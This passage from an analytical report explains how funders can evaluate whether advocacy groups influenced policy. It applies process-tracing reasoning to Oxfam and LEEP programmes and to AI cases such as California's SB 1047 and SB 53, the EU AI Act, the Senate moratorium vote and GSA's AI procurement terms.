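Since 2011, Oxfam's British organization has had a better way of choosing cases, picking projects at random for evaluations it calls Effectiveness Reviews. For campaigns aimed at policy, it has used process tracing. White and Phillips report that evaluators score both how far each hoped-for change happened and how much the campaign contributed to it. Oxfam expects these scores to be rough judgments.

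Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues (2018) brought together 24 of these reviews in *Influencing Policy and Civic Space*. Of the 15 projects whose reviews covered a change in policy, they judged eight (53 percent) successful. With so few projects, the true success rate for similar ones could be anywhere from about 27 to 79 percent. Projects that tried to give citizens and civil society groups more say in politics did better, with 15 successes out of 22.

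The 53 percent is probably an upper limit on how often Oxfam's projects influenced policy. Shephard and colleagues rated whether the policy had changed in a concrete way, and they did not test again whether Oxfam or its partners had caused each change. Some claims held up much better than others, even within one project:

| Project | Claimed change | What the evidence supported |
|---|---|---|
| Fundación Jubileo, Bolivia | The central bank adopts an official policy on external debt | A change in the bank's attitude, but no new policy |
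| Fundación Jubileo, Bolivia | The city of La Paz passes a law on citizens' oversight of public bodies | Strong evidence that Jubileo contributed |
| Routes to Solidarity, England | Leeds City Council links its data on gender and ethnicity to neighborhood statistics | The project contributed |
| Routes to Solidarity, England | Refugee centers adopt minimum standards for serving women | Weak evidence of any official change |
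| Fair Play for Africa | African health groups work together more | Partly true; an earlier campaign had already united groups in Malawi |

Jubileo gave technical help to the groups drafting the La Paz law, so there was a specific contribution to examine. The reviewer reported a claim that the law would have been impossible without Jubileo, but that may be too strong, since the city government supported the law and a new national constitution had just encouraged citizens to take part in politics. The English project counted as one success in the total, although its evidence was good for Leeds and weak elsewhere. A funder who reads "eight of 15" should therefore ask how large each change was.

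Every pathway to policy change that Shephard and colleagues identified involved working cooperatively with officials, which they call an insider strategy. They conclude that this strategy was necessary but not sufficient for success. Access to officials therefore works like a hoop test, as it did in the invented table of meetings. Their sample is too small to settle whether they are right, and one of the two pathways to policy change was based on only two projects.

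### The Think Tank Initiative

The Think Tank Initiative is closer to what funders of AI policy do, because it mostly gave organizations money to spend as they chose. Canada's International Development Research Centre ran it from 2008 to 2019 with six donors. According to NIRAS's *External evaluation of the think tank initiative (TTI) phase two, 2014-2019* (2019), the initiative supported 43 think tanks in 20 countries and cost well over C$200 million.

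Outside evaluators examined both phases. ODI's *Final Report of the External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative*, which covers the first phase, found substantial evidence of impact for individual think tanks but only some evidence at the country level. The result for individual think tanks may mean little more than that the grants made them stronger, as unrestricted money should. The country-level result is closer to a measure of influence.

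According to CIPPEC, an Argentine think tank, the evaluators collected 65 "stories of change" from people involved in the program and compared them with interviews and workshops involving 17 grantees. Comparing sources can expose a false story, but it can't show how typical the 65 were, because the people who supplied them had an interest in the program. Even if every story were accurate, the share of grants that changed a decision would remain unknown.

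The program's design makes the counterfactual harder to estimate. An evaluator of a grant for one campaign can ask what would have happened to one law without it. When a donor pays part of an organization's general costs for ten years, the evaluator has to estimate everything the organization would have done differently if it had been smaller or had different donors. Think tanks that nearly won a grant would make a useful comparison, although they may have found other funders.

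### How many years earlier?

A funder can quantify advocacy's influence on some rules by estimating how much earlier they came because of it. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) is a charity that persuades governments to ban lead paint, which harms children's brains. In late 2020 it tested paint on sale in Malawi, found high levels of lead and took the results to the country's standards bureau, which committed to regulating lead paint.

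LEEP didn't assume that Malawi would have allowed lead paint forever. Hu (2022), in *How Cost-Effective Is LEEP's Malawi Program?*, explains that Malawi would probably have acted eventually, so the charity's effect was to bring regulation forward. Roughly,

benefit = years gained × children protected each year × harm avoided per child

LEEP (2021) put the years gained at nine. It measured the harm avoided in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life, and converted lost income into the same unit. The program cost about $12 per DALY or equivalent prevented.

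LEEP makes clear that the nine years is a guess about how long someone else would have taken to test the paint and alert the government. If regulation would have come after three years anyway, the benefit would be about a third as large and the cost per DALY about $36. If it would have come after one year, the cost would be around $108. LEEP estimates that giving cash directly to poor people costs $746 for the same benefit. On the program's other assumptions, then, it would still look like a good use of money even if the guess were eight years too long.

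The other assumptions are uncertain too. The estimate depends on factories obeying the rule, so LEEP and the standards bureau later retested Malawian paint for changes in lead levels. The retesting can confirm that the rule worked, but it can't show when Malawi would have adopted one without LEEP.

In 2024 LEEP published a larger model covering 13 countries, which projects a cost of $4.49 per DALY or equivalent, with a 90 percent range from $0.78 to $12.93, and 46.6 million fewer children exposed to lead paint at home by 2100. LEEP calls the model "mostly predictive" because most of the countries had not yet begun to enforce their rules. The range reflects LEEP's uncertainty about the inputs but not the possibility that the model is wrong. Because LEEP built the model, someone outside the organization should check its guesses about what governments would have done without LEEP.

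The method suits lead paint because few others were working on the problem in Malawi and LEEP's tests gave the standards bureau new facts. When dozens of groups and a recent scandal are all putting pressure on a government to adopt the same AI rule, one group may bring the rule forward by only a few weeks, or not at all if another group would have given the same advice on the same day. An evaluator can still use the formula if the estimate of years gained counts only that group's effect.

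### Cases chosen for their success

Most published case studies examine campaigns already known to have succeeded, and this is their biggest weakness. Atlantic commissioned Patton's study after the Court had ruled the way Atlantic wanted. Patton used the case to develop a model of effective campaigning, with features such as a united coalition, a focused message and solid research. But the US cap-and-trade campaign was also large and well supported, and it failed. Without studies of failed campaigns, nobody can tell whether these features cause success or are simply common among serious campaigns.

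Random selection solves much of this problem at little cost. Seven of the 15 policy projects in Oxfam's random sample didn't succeed, so its reviews would have looked more impressive if staff had chosen the projects. But Shephard and colleagues point out that a random sample may contain too few projects of one kind, such as campaigns in repressive countries, for evaluators to learn what works there. A funder with enough money could draw most cases at random and choose a few for a particular purpose.

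### Polite and forgetful witnesses

Officials may tell an evaluator what they think the evaluator wants to hear. White and Phillips report that patients interviewed as they left the clinic in Madagascar expressed more satisfaction with their treatment than people surveyed at home. The two methods gave similar answers about facts such as whether the clinic had supplies. Evaluators should therefore give more weight to an official's answer about when a draft changed than to an opinion that a group was "very helpful".

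People also tend to attribute events to individuals rather than circumstances, which would make them overrate the advocate they remember. And they take credit when things go well. In a World Bank blog post, Howard White describes how the Bank did this when it assessed its loans tied to economic reform. If a country's economy grew, the Bank concluded that its own policies had worked, and if not, that the government had carried them out badly. Officials probably remember a good clause as their own idea in the same way, so interviews can understate a group's influence as well as exaggerate it.

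Interviewees also forget. Patton found that his had moved on to other work, and that documents helped them recall what had happened. City staff in the study by DellaVigna and colleagues remembered the results of old trials very accurately, but it is easier to remember whether a letter worked than which of several meetings led to a sentence in a law. An evaluator who interviews officials within a few months and brings the drafts should get better answers.

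### Who pays the evaluator

Atlantic paid for both the campaign and the study of it, and it kept hiring Patton's firm. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Utilization-Focused Evaluation* lists four grants between 2005 and 2014, worth $626,000. Patton and Sherwood, in *Creating Momentum*, later evaluated Atlantic's roughly $60 million of grants against the death penalty and again reached a favorable verdict, calling them "a contributing factor" in the growing movement for abolition. That claim is modest and probably true, since few people would expect $60 million to contribute nothing. There is no sign that Patton changed a finding to please Atlantic, but an evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to choose the more favorable of two reasonable interpretations.

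In developmental evaluation, a term Patton introduced in 1994, evaluators deliberately work closely with the advocacy group, meeting staff often and helping them change course. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) describes how evaluators did this for an Illinois campaign on sex education in schools. This may improve the campaign, but evaluators who then assessed its influence would be judging decisions they had helped make, so a funder that wants a verdict on influence should hire someone else.

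Cost is an obstacle to independent evaluation. Patton's study cost about a tenth as much as the campaign. At the same price, an evaluation of the Center for AI Policy would have taken about 12 percent of the $1.6 million it needed each year. A funder could afford such a study for a few grants, but not for every one.

Making evaluators independent would not remove all the disagreement either. When two members of Shephard's team separately read the same Oxfam reports and coded what each project had done and whether it had succeeded, they first agreed on only 61.4 percent of the codes. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree about half the time. The coders settled their differences by discussion, but most evaluations have only one reader, so nobody learns how much a second reader's verdict would have differed.

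## Traced cases: AI laws and regulations

The coders of Oxfam's reviews disagreed about evidence that other people had summarized. The drafts, letters and votes for several AI laws are public, so anyone can read them directly and apply the logic of the process-tracing tests.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The June version would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk, and would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee them (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

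On 23 July Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It wanted to replace most enforcement before harm occurs with liability afterward. Companies would write their own safety protocols, and if a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the company's protocol. The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. The table compares the wording at each stage, including SB 53, the law California eventually adopted.

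| Subject | Bill in June 2024 | Anthropic's request, July | Final SB 1047, August | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | Protocol quality counts toward "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care", with protocol quality a factor | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, but an existing agency takes some powers | No new regulator |
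| Public price lists for models and computing | Required | Delete | Deleted | None |
| Cloud companies check large customers | Required | Delete | Kept | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | No request | From 2026 | None |

Anthropic's letter has six main requests. Legislators met two of them (protocol quality and price lists) and partly met two more, on enforcement and the Frontier Model Division. They kept the customer checks and most of the whistleblower rules that Anthropic wanted to narrow. If a partial success counts as half, Anthropic got three of its six requests. In a second letter on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

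### Who changed SB 1047

Wiener publicly credited Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes the senator as saying that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed", though not all of them. This testimony comes from the person who made the decision, but Wiener also had a reason to name Anthropic, since a respected AI company's approval helped answer the charge that the bill would hurt the industry.

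Critics also saw Anthropic's influence. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI opposed the bill and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. He complained in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the changes would "appease a couple of leading AI companies".

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, credits the amendments more widely, to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. He writes that startups and larger companies had both objected to the price lists, so those would probably have been removed even without Anthropic's letter.

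The evidence is also weak on penalties. Anthropic objected that the state could sue for large sums when nobody had been harmed, and the August amendments limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk. But the June analysis already described the bill's remedies as available only in those cases. The limit apparently disappeared from a later draft, perhaps the 3 July one listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and then came back. Wiener had also promised in June to rework enforcement with another committee. Anthropic may have helped to restore a limit that was already in the bill in June.

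The best evidence concerns protocol quality. Anthropic proposed that the quality of a developer's protocol should help determine whether the developer had exercised reasonable care. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists factors for judging this, beginning with "the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol". Anyone could have suggested "reasonable care", which is a standard legal term, but linking it to the protocol is more distinctive. Calvin also describes the list of factors as new in August.

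This is strong evidence that Anthropic's letter changed the bill, and the protocol clause is the clearest example. The evidence that the letter affected the Frontier Model Division is moderate, because other critics also disliked the division.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, but their letter was dated 15 August, too late to have caused that day's amendments. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes and wrote that substantial problems remained. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*).

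Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so at that point Anthropic's influence on the amendments had not changed any law. In its second letter, Anthropic had told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", while admitting uncertainty. Newsom objected in his veto message that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic had wanted to keep the bill's cost threshold, so he disagreed with both the company and Wiener on this point.

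### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to advise on regulating AI. Their group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and issued the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and civil society groups.

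They also list what they changed. For example, they added whistleblower protections for people who aren't employees and strengthened their criticism of rules that rely only on the computing power used to train a model. They put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents, so that officials aren't overwhelmed with reports.

Such a list makes claims of influence easier to check, and few advisory groups publish one. But Bommasani and colleagues summarize the comments without naming who made them, and they attribute the revisions to further review and rapid changes in AI as well as to feedback. A group that asked for whistleblower protections for contractors could point to the new passage without knowing how many others had asked for the same thing. Its funder could compare the group's submission with the draft, the final report, and any other submissions made public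 by their senders. For most groups, this comparison would give weak or moderate evidence of influence.

Bommasani and colleagues thank 24 named people who reviewed the draft of 18 March before it became public, including Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Libgober found that advice to the Federal Reserve mattered most before a text became public. If the same was true here, a private review may have had more influence than a consultation response. An organization that counted only its consultation responses would leave out these reviews.

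Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report's emphasis on transparency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) presents the veto, the expert group and the new bill as one sequence. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The governor's request, the report and the bill's subject are strong evidence that the group as a whole had influence.

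SB 53 also included some changes that Anthropic had sought without success in 2024. It changed the reporting deadline to 15 days and left out the checks on cloud customers. It also bars developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their safety frameworks, which resembles Anthropic's earlier proposal to limit enforcement before any harm occurs mostly to honesty and transparency. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

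The match on 15 days is suggestive but not conclusive, because California's drafters could have taken the number from the EU's AI Act, which already gave providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report serious incidents. SB 53 also left out shared liability when a weak protocol contributes to a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The evidence that the 2024 letter shaped SB 53 is therefore moderate. The headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* suggests a simpler explanation, that Wiener needed a bill that industry would tolerate and Newsom would sign.

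Parts of the vetoed SB 1047 also reappeared in SB 53. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers to send a changed protocol to the regulator within ten business days. The final version would instead have required them to publish it within 30 days, and SB 53 has the same 30-day period. An evaluator who stopped tracking the bill at the veto would have recorded a failure for everyone who worked on those provisions. Anthropic's two letters would have counted as two outputs whether legislators had adopted all, half or none of its requests.

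### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

Anthropic's requests became public while legislators were still debating the bill. OpenAI's requests to the European Union stayed private until June 2023, when TIME published documents it had obtained through freedom of information requests.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. According to the Commission's record of a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI's staff worried that general-purpose systems would fall into that category. That September the company argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

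OpenAI also asked officials to drop a proposed amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI argued that other provisions requiring companies to disclose AI-generated content were enough.

The amendment did not appear in the version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 or in the final 2024 Act. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that it had provided the paper at policymakers' request and that the draft had since changed substantially.

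Officials may have asked for the paper, but the evidence that it had influence is weak. Members of the Parliament filed more than 3,000 amendments to the Act in 2022 and most were dropped, so the loss of one is not surprising. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. The disclosure rules OpenAI preferred were already in the Commission's original proposal, so OpenAI was partly defending the existing text, as many successful commenters in US rulemaking do.

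The final Act also placed new duties on companies like OpenAI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them and comply with copyright law. They face further duties if a model presents systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The 2021 proposal included none of these rules. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, two months after OpenAI's paper, and made general-purpose AI much harder for legislators to leave out.

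Whether OpenAI won therefore depends on the baseline. The result was a clear success compared with the amendment it opposed, but OpenAI's obligations grew compared with the 2021 proposal. To get a better answer, an evaluator would have to ask the officials who dropped the amendment whether they had read the paper and who else had objected. An output count would include at most one seven-page paper, and the Act contains no sentence to compare with it because OpenAI wanted a deletion.

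### The 99 to 1 vote

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. California's SB 53 became law three months later, and the clause could have prevented the state from enforcing it.

Opponents came from both parties and had very different reasons. Their main contributions were:

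| Who | What they did | What it might explain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 state attorneys general | Wrote to Congress in May | Early attention to the clause |
| About 260 state legislators from all 50 states | Wrote to Congress in June | Opposition in senators' home states |
| 17 Republican governors | Wrote to Republican leaders in late June | Permission for Republicans to object |
| Child-safety groups and the music industry | Campaigned to protect state laws on children and performers | Senator Marsha Blackburn's concerns |
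| AI policy groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation | Lobbied and organized opponents | Pressure on many offices at once |
| Steve Bannon and allies | Attacked the clause in conservative media | Pressure on Republicans |
| Senators Blackburn and Maria Cantwell | Led the amendment to remove it | The vote itself |

Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors". AI policy and child-safety groups celebrated it as a victory for their own campaigns. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, blamed outside interests, including China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader.

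The margin makes each of these accounts hard to test. The amendment needed 51 votes if all 100 senators voted, so 48 of its supporters could have switched sides and it would still have passed. A group that persuaded ten senators to vote yes would not have changed the result. Cruz also voted to remove the clause, so the final tally is a poor guide to what senators wanted.

The outcome was much less certain two days earlier. On 29 June Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and performers' rights. On 30 June she withdrew her support, arguing that the compromise could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". After that, the moratorium had little chance. An evaluator would do best to ask what happened in Blackburn's office in those 24 hours.

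Suppose the governors' letter and the calls from child-safety groups would each have been enough to change Blackburn's mind. Blackburn would still have withdrawn if either one had been missing, so neither made a difference by itself, even though together they decided the matter. Now suppose that Blackburn needed both. Each group could then truthfully claim that the deal would have survived without it, and a funder of both who added up their claims would credit them with 200 percent of the result. With ten groups the total could reach 1,000 percent, because influence in this sense isn't a fixed amount that the participants divide among themselves.

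The evidence is strong that Blackburn's reversal decided the outcome and that organized opposition contributed to it. The evidence that any one group contributed is weak, unless Blackburn or her staff say which argument or call mattered. A count of letters, calls and signatures would show that opposition was broad, but not which part of it was necessary.

Groups should also be careful about claiming that a victory will last. The vote kept a moratorium out of that bill, but it didn't settle whether states may regulate AI. Republicans tried again to override state AI laws later in 2025, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them.

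### Britain's action plan

In July 2024 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan from Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped organize the Bletchley summit. The government published the plan on 13 January 2025 and announced the same day that it was taking forward all 50 recommendations.

The plan's 100 percent acceptance rate is weak evidence of influence. The government could respond on the day of publication only because officials had already discussed the recommendations. Clifford could have dropped any that ministers were certain to refuse, and departments could have supplied ideas they wanted an outsider to endorse. The rate would probably have been very high even if ministers had already intended to do most of what the plan recommended.

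The plan's effect on computing power is easier to see. In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The plan then called for at least a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030, and in June 2025 the government committed £750 million to a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers changed their position after the advice, as they did on copyright. But scientists and Scottish politicians had also protested against the cancellation, and a government-wide spending review may have made money available. The evidence that the plan contributed is moderate.

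Other computing projects did not result from the plan. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, opened in July 2025, but the previous government had announced it in 2023. If the plan's supporters count every new machine as a result, they will include some that were already under way.

The government reported in January 2026 that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. That figure mixes very different kinds of actions. One recommendation asked for a long-term plan for AI infrastructure within six months, and the government published a computing roadmap in July 2025. It could deliver this output without building anything. The twentyfold increase depends on years of spending and can't be complete until much closer to 2030.

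On copyright, Clifford recommended that Britain make its rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the EU's. The government accepted this while its consultation on training AI with copyrighted works was still open, then abandoned its preferred option in March 2026. A count of accepted recommendations would have included this one as a success, although ministers gave up on it 14 months later.

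There is strong evidence that the plan organized the government's AI policy and gave departments deadlines. There is only weak evidence that most of the 50 measures began with the plan, without a list of what departments already intended to do before Clifford started work.

### Anthropic's draft for Congress

Evaluators of policy influence still have time to prepare for one case. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would not require licenses for the evaluators who test AI models. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed the ten-year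 moratorium on state AI laws as too blunt.

Evaluators can compare the leaked text, which is dated, with the bills legislators introduce when the new Congress begins in January 2027. They should first look for its provisions in older bills. Its test of imminent risk, for example, resembles Anthropic's 2024 letter, which proposed allowing enforcement before harm in cases of "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". But the June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 already mentioned an "imminent risk or threat to public safety", so the word "imminent" in a future bill would be poor evidence that Anthropic had written it.

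Publication also makes later matches harder to interpret, because any legislator or rival lobbyist can now copy the draft, while before the leak only its recipients could. Drafts that congressional offices wrote before 16 October would therefore be especially useful, together with a record of who received Anthropic's text and when. Anthropic's lobbying reports may show that it lobbied Congress on AI, but not which clauses a staffer pasted into a bill.

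The safety groups that criticized the draft also have a claim of influence to test. Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would revise it. If the next version overrides fewer state laws, evaluators will have versions from before and after the criticism, along with the company's own explanation for the change.

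## Traced cases: government purchasing and AI company behavior

Agencies that buy AI sometimes publish drafts of their rules and contract terms, so evaluators can compare dated versions as they would with a bill. But legislators rarely vote on these texts, so fewer people can explain why a sentence changed. AI companies publish even less than these agencies do.

### A letter about AI testing

On 17 March 2025 the Center for AI Policy, which stopped operating that June, wrote to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) about its rules on buying AI. The group's summary, *CAIP Letter to OMB Supports AI Testing in Government Procurement* (2025), urged OMB to "maintain and improve" its testing requirements. The group wanted tests for false outputs, failure to follow human commands, weak security, dangerous capabilities and leaks of protected data. It also wanted the US AI Safety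 Institute to coordinate testing across the government.

Seventeen days later OMB issued new rules, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which require agencies to test AI systems. Most of the testing terms were already in the memo that OMB (2024) had issued the previous September, although the group could truthfully have reported that OMB required testing shortly after receiving its letter.

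| Subject | September 2024 memo | April 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered by these terms | Systems that affect people's rights or safety | AI contracts more generally |
| Test data | Chosen by the agency and, where practicable, hidden from the vendor | Chosen by the agency and hidden from the vendor |
| Frequency of checks | Regular, for example quarterly | Regular, for example quarterly |
| Vendor's duty | Give agencies access and time to test | Give agencies access and time to test |
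| Test results | Contracts can't stop agencies from disclosing them | Contracts can't stop agencies from disclosing them internally |
| Serious AI incidents | Vendors report them within 72 hours or in a timely manner | No such requirement |

Goodman (2025) writes that the testing requirements for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI are gone. Those categories did disappear, along with the terms on testing for discrimination, but much of the other language survived and now covers more contracts. OMB didn't adopt the group's more distinctive requests. The new memo contains no tests for dangerous capabilities and gives the AI Safety Institute no role.

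OMB had other reasons to write a new memo. President Trump had ordered it in January to revise the old one, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). BSA (2025), a software industry group, had sent its own recommendations five days before the Center for AI Policy did. As a hypothetical example, an evaluator might think OMB would have kept the terms on testing with 95 percent probability if the letter mattered and 85 percent if it didn't. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.1.

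The letter could still have helped preserve the testing terms, which a comparison of the two memos would not show. The new administration was removing much of its predecessor's AI policy, and officials might have deleted the terms if nobody had defended them. To find out, an evaluator would need an OMB draft from before 17 March. If that draft already kept the terms, the letter probably only confirmed a choice officials had made. Without the draft, the evidence of influence is weak.

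The administration later moved closer to what the group had wanted. Fortune (2026) reported in May that officials were considering a working group on how to evaluate advanced AI systems before release, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This would raise the group's preference attainment score, although the group had closed almost a year earlier and Mythos is a much more likely cause.

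### Contract terms for federal AI

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government use. In March 2026 it published draft standard terms for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required vendors to license their systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing tasks because of the vendor's own policies. It would also have required vendors to follow "unbiased AI principles", which called for truthful answers and political neutrality. The principles came from a 2025 executive order. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a December 2025 OMB memo that told agencies how to apply the policy.

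GSA first allowed two weeks for comments, then added two more at industry's request, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Groups with different interests objected to the license. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, argued in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) that many harmful uses are legal, and gave the example of an agency that builds psychological profiles of people applying for disability benefits to find those least likely to appeal a refusal. Four non-profits, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), argued that the terms would force vendors to remove safeguards. The technology trade association NetChoice (2026) wanted narrower licenses to protect developers' commercial interests.

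GSA published a second draft on 17 June, invited comments until 3 August and announced listening sessions in the Federal Register (2026). At the end of September it issued final terms, which became mandatory on 19 October. The main changes were:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Required | Required | Mostly gone |
| Companies covered besides the main contractor | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Companies in listed roles, such as developer or operator | Subcontractors that handle government data |
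| "Government usage context" | Mentioned but not defined | Not defined | Defined |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs | "Reasonable" costs | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the order |

GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June. EPIC (2026) welcomed this, while PSC (2026), a contractors' group that had also commented on the first draft, welcomed the narrower license. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) doesn't attribute any change to a particular group but notes that the first draft had met substantial resistance from industry. The comments as a whole probably had influence, because GSA published its position, heard objections and retreated. The evidence that any one commenter had influence is weak. ARI's letter might have made no difference if vendors had already convinced GSA that they wouldn't sign.

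The "unbiased AI principles" are a more informative case. The non-profits criticized them in April, but GSA kept them in June. In August a slightly different coalition made much the same criticism, and GSA then removed most of the principles. If the argument had been enough by itself, GSA should have acted on it in June. Companies also objected in the second round. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counted over 75 comments and reported that companies were warning they might look for government business outside GSA. Those warnings may have influenced GSA more than the non-profits' repeated criticism, though GSA may also have needed more time to work out a replacement.

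In the clearest case of uptake, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, proposed three questions at a July listening session for deciding which information about the government's use of AI needs protection: whether the information exists because of government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone can work that out from many records even if no single record shows it. Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’* that the final terms define "government usage context" with nearly the same questions. The law firm's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists the definition as new since June.

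The phrase "government usage context" appeared in GSA's March draft, so Tillipman can't have supplied it. The three-part test is much more distinctive and its timing fits, so it is strong evidence that Tillipman influenced the definition, although an evaluator should check whether another commenter proposed the same test first.

Nvidia has a weaker claim to influence. It wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final terms cover subcontractors according to whether they handle government data, but other companies had raised the same problem. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA kept it but changed some of the provisions that companies like Palantir had criticized.

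GSA has made all these claims harder to check. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), Will reports that the agency doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line list of changes. A spokesperson attributed the changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone. Funders should therefore collect grantees' submissions and ask GSA staff about them soon.

New terms also don't guarantee that agencies or vendors will behave differently. GSA can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase kept from the March version, and decide for itself what that means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the non-profits that commented, thinks the final version reduces the room for political pressure on vendors but doesn't eliminate it. GSA could also change the terms again during formal rulemaking, which will include another round of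 comments.

### Amsterdam's clauses

In 2018, Amsterdam wrote standard contract clauses that required suppliers of algorithmic systems to explain how their systems worked. Experts working with the European Commission based model EU clauses on them in 2023 and acknowledged the source. They updated the EU clauses in 2025 to match the AI Act.

This acknowledgment leaves little doubt that Amsterdam influenced the text, and it is much better evidence than similar wording would be. The effect on purchasing is less certain. Public buyers can choose whether to use the model clauses, and a city that copies them still needs staff who can read the supplier's technical documents. An evaluator could sample recent AI contracts, count how many contain the clauses, and ask buyers what information they received only because of them.

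### How responsible scaling policies spread

The clearest case of outside advice spreading among AI companies concerns responsible scaling policies. These policies state which dangerous capabilities a company will test its models for and what safeguards it will need before it continues. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, developed the idea in 2023. The team later became METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

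Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework and wrote that the framework had inspired its approach. This is strong evidence of influence because it is specific testimony from the organization that made the decision. The publication dates alone would suggest that ARC Evals had copied Anthropic, since ARC Evals published its own explanation of the idea a week later.

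Two things make the size of that influence harder to judge. A young company that wants people to trust its safety policy benefits from association with an independent evaluator. Also, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders, so they may have developed parts of the idea together before either organization wrote it down.

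The evidence is weaker for the companies that followed. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024 that referred to the wider discussion of responsible scaling. By then the British government had also asked companies to describe their safety policies before the Bletchley summit and had listed responsible scaling among its recommended practices. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. METR counted 12 companies with one by March 2025, including some that had joined the commitment after the summit.

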